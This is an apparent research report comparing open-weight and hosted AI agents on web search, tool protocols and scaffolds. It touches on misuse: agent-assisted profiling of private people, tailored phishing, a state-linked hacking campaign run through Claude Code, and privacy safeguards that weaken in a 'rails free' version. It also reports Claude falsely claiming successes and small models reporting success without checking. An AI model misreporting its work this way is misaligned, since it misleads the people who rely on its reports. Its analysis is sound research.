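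Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

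This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving an LLM a search tool either, because both groups had the web. It measures what LLMs add for people who can already search. It does show how much practical skill some novices can get from ordinary web resources. In the group without LLMs, 55.3% kept human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers, a task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on learning from a mentor. In the group with LLMs, 68.8% did.

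Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as keeping equipment sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. A model with a search tool could direct someone to a good video, but it would be less useful if it replaced the video with a written summary.

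The LLMs were also unreliable on a DNA assembly task, often suggesting the wrong sequences or materials. People with LLMs requested materials sooner than those without, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems trained specifically for biology make fewer errors of this kind. General web search may therefore matter less for such work than specialised software that can analyse a sequence and check the result.

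A study designed to isolate the effect of model search would give every participant a web browser and the same model, but let the model search for only half of them. The other half could still find pages themselves and paste them into the conversation. Comparing the groups would show how much better or faster a model searches than its user does.

### Finding information about a particular person

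Search is likely to help most when the task concerns a particular person. Most people appear rarely or never in a model's training data, and details such as jobs and addresses change. OpenAI tests this kind of knowledge with PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and the ChatGPT agent card report the scores below. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly.

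| System | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% |
| Deep research | 86% | 13% |
| ChatGPT agent | 94.3% | 4.3% |
| o3 with browsing | 96.6% | 2.4% |

The deep research product searches and reads many websites before answering. It scored 31 points higher than o1, but search may not explain the whole difference, because the product runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI trained specifically for browsing. A comparison of the same model with and without search would be better evidence. OpenAI notes that o3 scored higher with browsing than in the tests for its original system card, which did not allow browsing.

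Some of the remaining errors came from the tests. When asked about a well-known person's children, the deep research system sometimes correctly named more of them than the outdated answer key listed. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, ChatGPT agent answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI examined the answers and found that the agent's more thorough research had sometimes exposed possible flaws in the marking, such as inaccurate information on Wikipedia.

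PersonQA asks for individual facts, at least some of them about famous people, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can compile a good profile of a private person. To do that, an agent has to tell apart people with the same name, decide which pages to believe, and connect details from sites that don't mention each other. OpenAI warns that details which reveal little separately can give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life when combined. A person could do the same work by hand, but an agent can repeat it for a long list of names with very little extra effort from its user.

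OpenAI's privacy tests measured whether the deep research system would refuse such work. On 55 requests written by people, the released version followed the company's rules on personal data 96% of the time (about 2 failures). A version labelled "rails free", presumably without some of the protections, followed them 69% of the time (about 17 failures). On 200 artificially generated requests, the scores were 98% and 78%. In a similar test, ChatGPT agent correctly refused 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy.

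The gap between the two versions of deep research suggests that much of the protection came from measures OpenAI had added, including further training, a list of blocked content and monitoring for abuse. Someone who connects an open-weight model to a search service would not face these measures. The refusal scores do not measure how accurate or complete a profile would be if the system agreed to write one.

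A tester working for OpenAI used deep research to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group known for promoting and facilitating violence. This is a single case, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the same search would have taken by hand. It does show that the information useful to a misuser may be current contact details, which a model's weights are unlikely to contain.

Tailored phishing, in which a fraudulent message refers to the recipient's real circumstances, needs convincing writing and accurate details. A model can produce the writing without any tools, but it usually has to look up the recipient's employer, colleagues or recent travel. Researchers could measure the effect of search by having the same model write to the same consenting volunteers with and without looking them up, then comparing how many respond. Comparing AI-written messages with human-written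 ones would mix the effect of search with the effect of better writing.

Identifying the owner of an anonymous account is a different problem because the search begins without a name. The model has to infer details such as a profession or home town from the account's posts and use them to look for possible matches. It can find candidates through search, but choosing among them takes reasoning, and a wrong choice could expose an innocent person. PersonQA gives the model a name, so even a perfect score would not show that it could identify an anonymous account's owner. A useful test would need to use accounts whose owners the researchers already knew and count false identifications as well as correct ones.

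## Can someone running a downloaded model get equally good web search?

Someone who runs a downloaded model can get web search software for free, but usually has to pay a company for the search results. In the tests below, paid search services worked about as well as the search built into one leading provider's products. Open-weight models more often fell short in how well they used search.

### The parts of a search tool

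| Part | What it does | What a self-hosted user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Downloads pages and follows their links to find more | Free code, plus constant downloading and websites that allow it |
| Index | Records which pages contain which words or subjects | Free code, large disks and regular updates |
| Ranking | Puts the most useful pages first | Free code and models, though large search engines can also learn from what their users click |
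| Fetching | Downloads a page that the model has chosen | Free code, though some sites block it |
| Reading | Removes menus and adverts and selects text to show the model | Free code |

Free ranking methods range from simple to fairly sophisticated. BM25, a method from the 1990s, scores pages by the query words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. A dense retriever uses a small AI model to turn the query and each page into lists of numbers, then picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can match "cherry blossom" to a page that only mentions "flowering".

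A private index can be large without depending on a commercial search service. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put 553 million documents into a 559 GB BM25 index, which fits on one ordinary disk. But the collection is a snapshot, so it contains nothing published later, and it covers only part of the web. *CMASS* also tried to adapt the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, so that these documents could answer them, but only 80 passed its checks. Some of the others may have failed because BM25 missed a document that was in the collection, so the coverage is probably better than 80 out of 830 suggests.

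Keeping an index current is harder for one person than building it once, because the crawler has to keep revisiting pages. A shared public index would spread that work among many people. OpenWebSearch.eu, an EU-funded project, opened a pilot version of one in 2025.

### Renting search from a company

The tools in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of how well models find recent facts, are typical of what a self-hosted user can rent. Every model sent its queries to Serper, which returned up to ten results each time. Another service, Jina, downloaded the pages the model chose and extracted the text.

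Running a downloaded model at home hides the conversation from the model's developer, but a search company still receives every query, usually knows which account sent it, and can refuse to serve the customer. A long task can leave a detailed record. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.1 made about 65 searches and page visits per question. *LiveBrowseComp* found that, in every model it examined, more than half of the queries started from information in the model's own reasoning rather than in the search results. The queries may therefore reveal guesses the model generated as well as what the user asked. Only someone with a private index can search without leaving such a record elsewhere.

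A rented search service can also shut down. Microsoft closed its Bing Search APIs in August 2025 and directed developers to a search tool inside its own service for AI agents. Other companies resell results they collect from Google. Reddit sued several companies, including SerpApi, over such collection in October 2025, and Google sued SerpApi that December. If courts stop the practice, self-hosted models could lose a common source of search results.

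Some websites are trying to keep AI crawlers out. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, began blocking these crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. The newsletter *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* has since reported that Cloudflare moved again to cut off crawlers. Blocking makes it harder to start a new search index and may favour companies that already have one or can pay for access.

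Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Perplexity sell search services for AI agents. A self-hosted model can use them in much the same way as a hosted one.

### What a research task costs

Perplexity charged $5 per 1,000 searches when it opened its search service to developers in September 2025. Anthropic had introduced its own web search tool that May at $10 per 1,000.

Suppose a research task takes 45 searches and 20 page reads, which matches GLM 5.1's total of 65. The searches cost about 23 cents at Perplexity's price and 45 cents at Anthropic's. The user's computer can download the pages, so the only cost of reading them is having the model process the text.

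That text can be cheap. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, ran models on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a free local index, so their costs cover only the models. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $28.90 in total, or about 3.5 cents per question. GPT-5.5 cost about 35 cents. If the example task used a similar amount of text, V4 Flash with Perplexity's search would cost about 26 cents, nearly all of it for the searches. (The true figure could be higher, because Hsu and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes.)

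Actual bills can be lower, since many questions need fewer searches. In *BrowseComp* results from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, V4 Flash with Perplexity cost an average of 7.6 cents per question, including the model and the search. GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own search cost 68 cents. Price is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from giving a downloaded model good search.

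### One model with several search services

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, each with a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. A typical question describes a person or institution through several obscure clues and asks for the name. OpenRouter ran the same models with different search services and let each model search for up to 25 turns.

| Model | Perplexity | Parallel | Exa | OpenAI's own search |
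|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.0% | 56.0% | 68.4% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with OpenAI's own search than with any of the rented services, and it scored lowest with OpenAI's when limited to one turn or to five. The open-weight V4 Flash with Perplexity scored within a point of Sol with OpenAI's search. Each of those two scores comes from about 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gap could be larger.

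The choice of search service moved scores by about 5 to 18 points, with the smallest range for Sol and the largest for Luna. The number of searches mattered more. V4 Flash with Parallel scored 20.0% with one turn, 35.2% with five and 69.1% with 25. When OpenRouter's software ran a single search before Claude Opus 5 started its answer, instead of letting the model search for itself, Opus scored only 11% or 12%. (It also ran at a lower reasoning setting in that test.)

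OpenRouter's test compares search services rather than finished products. The models received only excerpts from the results and could not open a full page or run code, both of which hosted products often allow. Opening full pages can help considerably, at least for a model that opens them when needed. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that a page-reading tool raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%. The open-weight Qwen3-32B, which opened about one page for every four questions, improved only from 10.4% to 11.7%.

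### How much comes from the retriever and how much from the model

A live search service can change between two runs, which makes it hard to tell why one agent did better. Chen and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same 100,195 documents. They used OpenAI's o3 to search for pages that supported the BrowseComp answers, paid students to check them, and added misleading pages on similar subjects. They kept 830 of the original questions. The models searched the collection with either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever that is also free to download.

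| Model | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The better retriever added 14 points for both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and GPT-5 led gpt-oss-120B by 27 points with either retriever. The retriever therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between gpt-oss-120B with the weaker retriever and GPT-5 with the better one, and the model accounts for the other two-thirds. These shares would differ for another pair of models, as with scaffolds.

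Qwen3-32B's low scores had little to do with understanding the documents. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents at the start, it answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4.1. But when it had to search for itself, it averaged less than one search per question despite being instructed to use the search tool, while GPT-5 averaged more than 20. Raising the smaller gpt-oss model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 24 per question and its score from 13.4% to 34.6% with the dense retriever.

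Some of the dense retriever's apparent advantage came from poor BM25 settings. Hsu and colleagues tuned BM25 for long documents, kept up to 1,000 results per search instead of five, and gave the model separate tools for searching, browsing the results and reading. GPT-5 then scored 74.6% with BM25. Under the same grading, the earlier system had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. The code is public, so a self-hosted user could copy all of these changes.

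The gap between open and closed models was also smaller among the newer models that Hsu and colleagues tested, all using the same BM25 index. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 71.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 69.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 68.1%. GPT-5.5, the best closed model, led V4 Pro, the best open-weight one, by about 12 points, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus.

The retriever returned almost the same share of the needed documents for GPT-5.5 (94.7%) and V4 Flash (94.5%), so GPT-5.5's lead did not come from better search results. But a model saw only the top five excerpts from each list of results unless it asked for more. GPT-5.5 saw excerpts from 73.6% of the needed documents and V4 Flash from 67.9%. V4 Pro saw excerpts from only 60.0% but answered more questions correctly than V4 Flash, so using the evidence well also matters.

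### Larger collections and smaller models

Searching is easier in BrowseComp-Plus than on the web because its collection is small and contains every document needed to answer the questions. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding web pages until the collection held almost 10 million documents. Qwen3-32B's score with the dense retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used a collection about 5,500 times larger than the original, with no documents chosen for the questions. On the 80 questions adapted from BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0%, while the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 27.5% and 16.3%. Gemma made slightly more tool calls than Sol, and Qwen made more than twice as many, but each found evidence for only 31% of the facts needed to justify the answers, compared with 76% for Sol.

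Gemma and Qwen are far smaller than the leading open-weight models, so the gap is weak evidence of how DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 would perform. It matters most to someone who can only run a model on a home computer. Sol also answered 52.5% of the questions without searching, compared with 16.3% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen.

The smaller models were also weak on questions that ask for a complete list, such as naming every member of a committee who later became a judge. Accepting correct but incomplete lists raised Gemma's score by 15.5 points and Qwen's by 14.1, but Sol's by only 2.8. The smaller models apparently stopped too early more often. A user who needs only one good example would lose less by choosing them.

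### Finding facts that no model has memorised

Scores on older web-search questions reflect memory as well as search skill, because a model that already suspects the answer needs search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that the open-weight MiniMax M2.5, with no tools, got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four tries.

To separate the two, its researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, drawn from records of films, sport, earthquakes, newly disclosed software flaws and similar subjects. Without searching, every model got less than 2% right. The models then scored as follows when given the same search service, page reader and scaffold.

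| Test | Seven open-weight models | Four closed models |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 51.4–68.0% | 67.0–77.3% |
| LiveBrowseComp | 28.0–38.3% | 40.0–43.2% |

Every closed model beat every open-weight model on the recent questions in LiveBrowseComp, but the best closed model led the best open-weight model by only 4.9 points, compared with 9.3 on BrowseComp. Some of the lead on BrowseComp may therefore come from what closed models remember. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried. Four of the seven open-weight models scored higher, one of them (Kimi-K2.6) by less than a point.

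The ranking of models also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven models but came second among the open-weight models on the recent questions. A BrowseComp score alone is not a reliable measure of how well a model would find new information about a person or a software flaw.

### Open and hosted research agents

OpenAI launched its deep research product in February 2025, and within days Hugging Face published Open Deep Research, a free scaffold that searches the web and writes its actions as Python code. It scored about 55% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, compared with about 67% for OpenAI's product. But it got that score using OpenAI's closed model o1, so Hugging Face had reproduced only the software, not the weights.

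By mid-2026, developers of open-weight models were reporting BrowseComp scores close to those of hosted products. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a public table of results, gives 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Opus scored 88.5% when several copies worked together. More recently, LLM Reference lists Moonshot's own figure of 92.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could take up to 500 steps per question.

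The developers measured these scores themselves, with different tools and limits, and independent tests have produced much lower ones. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a BrowseComp score of 61.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro using Serper, and *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reports 61.5%, both about 22 points below DeepSeek's figure.

Context management probably explains part of the difference. The *LiveBrowseComp* scaffold did not summarise or drop old text. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), the open-weight GLM-5.0 scored 44.6% on BrowseComp in a plain loop, 54.2% when the scaffold kept only the latest material and a summary, and 60.0% with a more elaborate method called FoldAgent.

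Recent GAIA results are less useful for comparing open and hosted agents. Starace tested only closed models, and his two planning scaffolds used each provider's own search where available, so his scores don't show how an open-weight model with rented search would do on the same questions.

### What a self-hosted user still lacks

Search speed does not seem to be a problem. In OpenRouter's tests, V4 Flash with Perplexity took an average of 2.3 minutes per question, and GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's search took 2.9. But V4 Flash ran on a company's servers in those tests, and it could be much slower on a user's own machine.

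Access to blocked or licensed pages is harder to judge, because the tests tend to leave such pages out. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 of 1,142 questions because their software failed to download at least one page that o3 had cited. Some of the failed addresses were invented, but others belonged to real pages that were difficult to copy. A hosted product whose owner has paid publishers for access might answer more of these questions.

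Missing pages can also lead a model to abandon an answer it already had. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and had six open-weight models search the rest. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without search and 8.0% with it, and the other five also did worse with search. Many of the remaining documents had been chosen to mislead, so an ordinary gap in an index should do less damage. Still, a user with a poor index may sometimes get better answers by turning search off.

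The largest measured shortfall is in the model's skill at searching, which a developer can improve through training. *Glasseek* (2026) describes Glasseeker-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained specifically for long searches. It scored 61.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 52.0% for the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B, which is three times its size, and 65.8% for the closed GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's score may come from a different search setup, so the 4-point gap is approximate. At 16 bits per parameter, Glasseeker's weights take up about 18 GB, which fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

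## How quickly have open tool protocols and agent frameworks reproduced hosted features?

Developers of open software have usually released a working version of a new hosted feature within about three months, and they released long-term memory before hosted products did. Matching the hosted feature's performance has sometimes taken much longer, partly because performance also depends on the model. A shared format for connecting models to tools has made hosted features easier to copy.

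### How MCP connects a model to a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for the messages between an AI application and the programs that give it tools or data. The application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop, is called the host, and the programs are called servers. The host has a separate component, called a client, for communicating with each server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

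Suppose a library runs an MCP server for its catalogue, and a user asks a model whether a certain book is available.

1. The client sends the server a request called "tools/list".
2. The server replies with a description of each tool. One is called "find_book". The description explains what the tool does and lists its inputs, a title (required) and a branch (optional).
3. The host puts this description in the model's context.
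4. The model writes a call that names "find_book" and gives the title.
5. The host intercepts the call, and the client passes it to the server in a "tools/call" request.
6. The server searches the catalogue and returns a line of text, "two copies, one on the shelf". The host adds the line to the context, and the model answers the user.

The server doesn't need to be told which model wrote the call, so an open-weight model can use the same catalogue of tools as Claude or GPT if it can choose a suitable tool and fill in the inputs correctly.

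Without a shared format such as MCP, each model may need its own connector for each tool, so ten models and 50 tools would need 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With a shared format, each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. An eleventh model would add 50 connectors without the shared format and one with it. The 500 is a worst case, because models that accept the same call format could share connectors before MCP existed. The 60 may also be too high, because the MCP client is part of the scaffold. Someone who loads a new open-weight model into a scaffold that already supports MCP may not have to write a connector.

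MCP covers only the exchange of information. According to its documentation, how the model is used and how its context is managed depend on each application. The protocol also doesn't make a service free or open to everyone. A server can run on the user's own machine, where nobody else sees the calls, or on a company's machines, where the company can require a login and refuse access to customers.

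### From one company's protocol to a shared one

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). It published the specification, software for developers, and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems, including Puppeteer, a free program that controls a web browser.

OpenAI adopted MCP four months later, announcing on 26 March that developers could connect MCP servers to its Agents SDK, a free toolkit for building agents (quoted in Willison, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. At about the same time, according to VentureBeat, Microsoft announced support for MCP and released an MCP server for Playwright, another browser-control program. OpenAI later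 made MCP the basis for connectors and apps in ChatGPT.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) states that the project's maintainers would stay in charge. By then, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT all supported MCP, and developers had published more than 10,000 active public servers. Claude's directory listed just over 75 connectors.

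A self-hosted user gains less than the number of MCP servers suggests, because many of the useful ones connect to paid services. In the investment banking tests by Lau and colleagues, for example, agents used MCP to reach company filings and a market data platform. US company filings are free to read, but the commercial market data platforms that bankers use charge for access. Supporting the protocol is rarely the obstacle. Lau and colleagues report that most of the ready-made agents in their testing framework could already handle files, run code and call MCP tools.

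Monthly downloads of MCP's developer software rose from 97 million in December 2025 to more than 400 million in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems download such software repeatedly, so the figures aren't a count of users.

Open developers also get new versions of the protocol as early as anyone. The July 2026 version made every request self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it without a record of earlier messages. On release day, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project had free developer software ready in four programming languages, while Anthropic was still adding support to its Claude products.

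### What the open frameworks supply

An open framework is free software that serves as a scaffold. Six of the best-known frameworks differ mainly in how much functionality they provide.

| Framework | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | A loop of roughly 100 lines of Python in which the model types commands |
| smolagents | A Hugging Face library for agents that act by writing and running Python code |
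| OpenHands | File editing, web browsing and a Python session, with a kit for building other agents |
| OpenCode | A complete programming agent with tools for files and commands |
| Goose | A general agent that can take on new tools through MCP |
| OpenClaw | A personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, answers through messaging apps and keeps a memory |

All six can work with a choice of models, and users have to supply the model and any paid search or data services. Goose is an example of how closely open and commercial projects now overlap. The Decoder reports that Block released it in early 2025, and it joined the Agentic AI Foundation on the same day as MCP.

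More features in an agent framework don't reliably produce better results. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 384 of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 388 with the far larger OpenHands.

The same is true of some recent open-weight models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and PI, another very simple scaffold, on 642 programming tasks. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 97.7% in OpenCode, and GLM-5.3's three scores were within a point of each other. But these models solved almost every task, which left little room for the scaffolds to differ. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode but 41 in PI. Inkling, a weaker model, solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in PI.

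### The layers of one espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic also described where the parts of the attackers' system came from.

Anthropic supplied two of the layers, the Claude model and the Claude Code scaffold that ran it. The attackers built their own framework to divide the work among several copies of Claude and used MCP servers to connect those copies to other programs. For the security work, they relied mostly on standard open-source tools and wrote little of their own.

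Of these layers, only Claude's weights were unavailable outside a hosted service. OpenCode or another free program could have replaced Claude Code, and the tools and the protocol were already public. The account doesn't show whether an open-weight model would have worked as well as Claude. Even Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, and a less capable model might have done so more often. Anthropic is the only source for these details, and it did not publish the technical evidence that outsiders would need to check them.

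### How long the first open versions took

The table below gives the time between the launch of a hosted feature and an early open version of it. "Open" means software that anyone can download and run, even if it calls a closed model. A negative number means the open version came first, and a dash means the two have no comparable scores.

| Hosted feature and launch | Early open version | Model behind the open version | Days between | Shortfall at first |
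|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution: ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, 6 July 2023 | Open Interpreter, early September 2023 | GPT-4 or the open-weight Code Llama | About 60 | – |
| Memory: ChatGPT, 13 February 2024 | MemGPT, 12 October 2023 | Mainly GPT-4 | −124 | – |
| Coding agent: Devin, 12 March 2024 | SWE-agent, 2 April 2024 | GPT-4 | 21 | About 1.6 points on SWE-bench |
| Computer control: Claude, 22 October 2024 | UI-TARS, 21 January 2025 | Its own open weights | 91 | None on OSWorld |
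| Deep research: ChatGPT, 2 February 2025 | Open Deep Research, 4 February 2025 | o1 | 2 | About 12 points on GAIA |
| Reusable skills: Claude, 16 October 2025 | Agent Skills as an open standard, 18 December 2025 | Any suitable model | 63 | – |

Reusable skills are folders of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that a model opens when a task needs them. Anthropic published the format for other developers to use, so the 63 days measure how long the company waited to publish it rather than how long copying took. Open projects could probably have read these folders sooner, since the folders contain mostly ordinary text.

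The lags also depend on the starting point. Google launched its Deep Research product in December 2024, before OpenAI launched its own. Measured from Google's launch, the lag is 55 days instead of two. For computer control, open scaffolds that let closed models operate a desktop existed before Anthropic's launch. The table lists ByteDance's UI-TARS because its weights were open too.

These six features were all fairly easy to copy because they mostly required code. A feature that depends on a private index or licensed data could take far longer, so the table doesn't show the typical lag for hosted features.

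### From a working copy to equal performance

Developers reproduced the software behind OpenAI's deep research in days, but took months to match the full system's performance with open-weight models. Hugging Face built its copy in two days, though it still ran on OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's product scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts. In November 2025, 277 days after OpenAI's launch, Moonshot reported 60.2% for its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot ran that test itself, and other open-weight models may have matched OpenAI's score a little earlier.

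Even when a downloadable model matches a hosted product, it may soon fall behind. ByteDance reported that UI-TARS completed 24.6% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, compared with 22.0% for Claude, the first hosted product to offer this feature. Two days later, OpenAI launched a computer-using agent and reported a score of 38.1%.

Guo and colleagues compared scaffolds alone, using SWE-bench Verified results collected from public sources, and concluded that model developers' own scaffolds score about 2 to 4 points higher than the best open ones. The table shows their figures for the percentage of bugs fixed.

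| Model | Best open scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2 | 63.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 family | 72.8 | 80.0 | 7.2 |

Only two of the five rows fall within the claimed range. For the two older Claude models, the difference is half a point or less. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-5 row compares different model versions or settings.

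They attribute the 2 to 4 points to scaffold choices, such as better prompts, choosing among several candidate solutions and using more computing power. But they also warn that the developers' results are not controlled comparisons, which weakens this explanation. Reasoning settings alone can have an effect of the same size. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended reasoning and 74.4% with a medium setting. Open-weight users can also pay for more reasoning or more attempts, so only part of the margin would reflect software they lack.

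Results for the same scaffold can differ by more than the supposed margin between scaffolds. Guo and colleagues report 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent with added tools, while *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports 66.6% for the same model in SWE-agent. Different versions or settings probably explain the gap. The Confucius scaffold, which was built by researchers outside Anthropic, scored 74.6% with this model, 1.9 points more than Anthropic's own scaffold.

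Outside scaffolds did much better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with a public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a scaffold called TongAgents. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The large leads may shrink on other work, because teams that enter a leaderboard often tune their software for the test, while a commercial coding product has to serve many kinds of customers. Still, outsiders can sometimes get more from a closed model than its developer's product does, even without access to the weights.

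### What the Claude Code leak added

Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code in March 2026. The leak could have helped users of open-weight models if the code contained methods that nobody outside the company had worked out.

The leak of Claude Code's source probably brought only a small gain, since Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well in OpenCode as in Claude Code, or better. People could already run these models in Claude Code without the leaked source, because the program ran on users' computers and could connect to other companies' models. The leak mainly revealed how the program worked, which could still save time for someone building a competitor.

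Claude Code may be more useful with Claude than with other models. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents reproduce published research results, when run in Claude Code. Anyone with access to a Claude model could already use the two together, and the leaked source code doesn't give anyone else access to Claude.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that scaffolds may need as much protection as weights. One defence they suggest is to make the scaffold depend on services that only the company or approved organisations can reach, so that a stolen copy would lack some of its functions. Outsiders could still write their own version, which took them no more than three months for most of the features above.

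### Scaffolds for models on home computers

The frameworks above mostly assume a large, capable model. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a framework for models with one to nine billion parameters, which fit on a consumer graphics card. Models this small often stop before producing the requested file, repeat the same action until time runs out, or report success without checking. Mingbird checks the working folder itself and rejects the model's report of success if the checks fail.

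Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with Goose, OpenCode and agent-mini, another open scaffold. They ran four models on 18 tasks in each scaffold, for a total of 288 runs. The tasks required the models to produce files, and a program scored the results from 0 to 1. Mingbird averaged 0.886, while the other three averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the next best scaffold scored 0.271.

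Many of the failures happened because the models stopped early. With the three other scaffolds, the two-billion-parameter model scored zero in 31 of 54 runs. All but one of the 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. With one of these scaffolds, the models used no tools in 21 of 72 runs.

Wang and Huang designed both the test and the winning scaffold, which is a reason for caution about the size of its lead. They ran the tests on Windows, but they describe the three competing scaffolds as designed for large cloud models and Unix-like systems. They also switched off the models' reasoning, although reasoning might have helped with some of the planning.

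A separate experiment, on 18 tasks that had not been used in designing Mingbird, gives stronger evidence that the completion checks help. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the average score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246), and putting the same instruction in the task text didn't make up for the missing checks. In ten tasks meant to trigger particular features, two other features changed what the model did without detectably affecting the score, three were never used, and another removed information it was supposed to protect.

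A better scaffold can therefore make a very small model much more reliable at simple office and programming work. It doesn't add knowledge or reasoning ability, so the model would probably still fail at tasks beyond its ability, however often the software prompted it to continue.

### Models that improve scaffolds

Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird's features by hand, but a model can also do this work. It proposes a change to a scaffold, a program tests the new version on a set of tasks, and the model uses the results to choose the next change. Several published systems, including ADAS and AFlow, automatically search for better scaffolds.

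*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applied the idea to a coding agent that edited its own source code. The agent began with a simple scaffold and kept an archive of earlier versions, so it could return to one that initially looked less promising. Its score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50% without changes to the weights of its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

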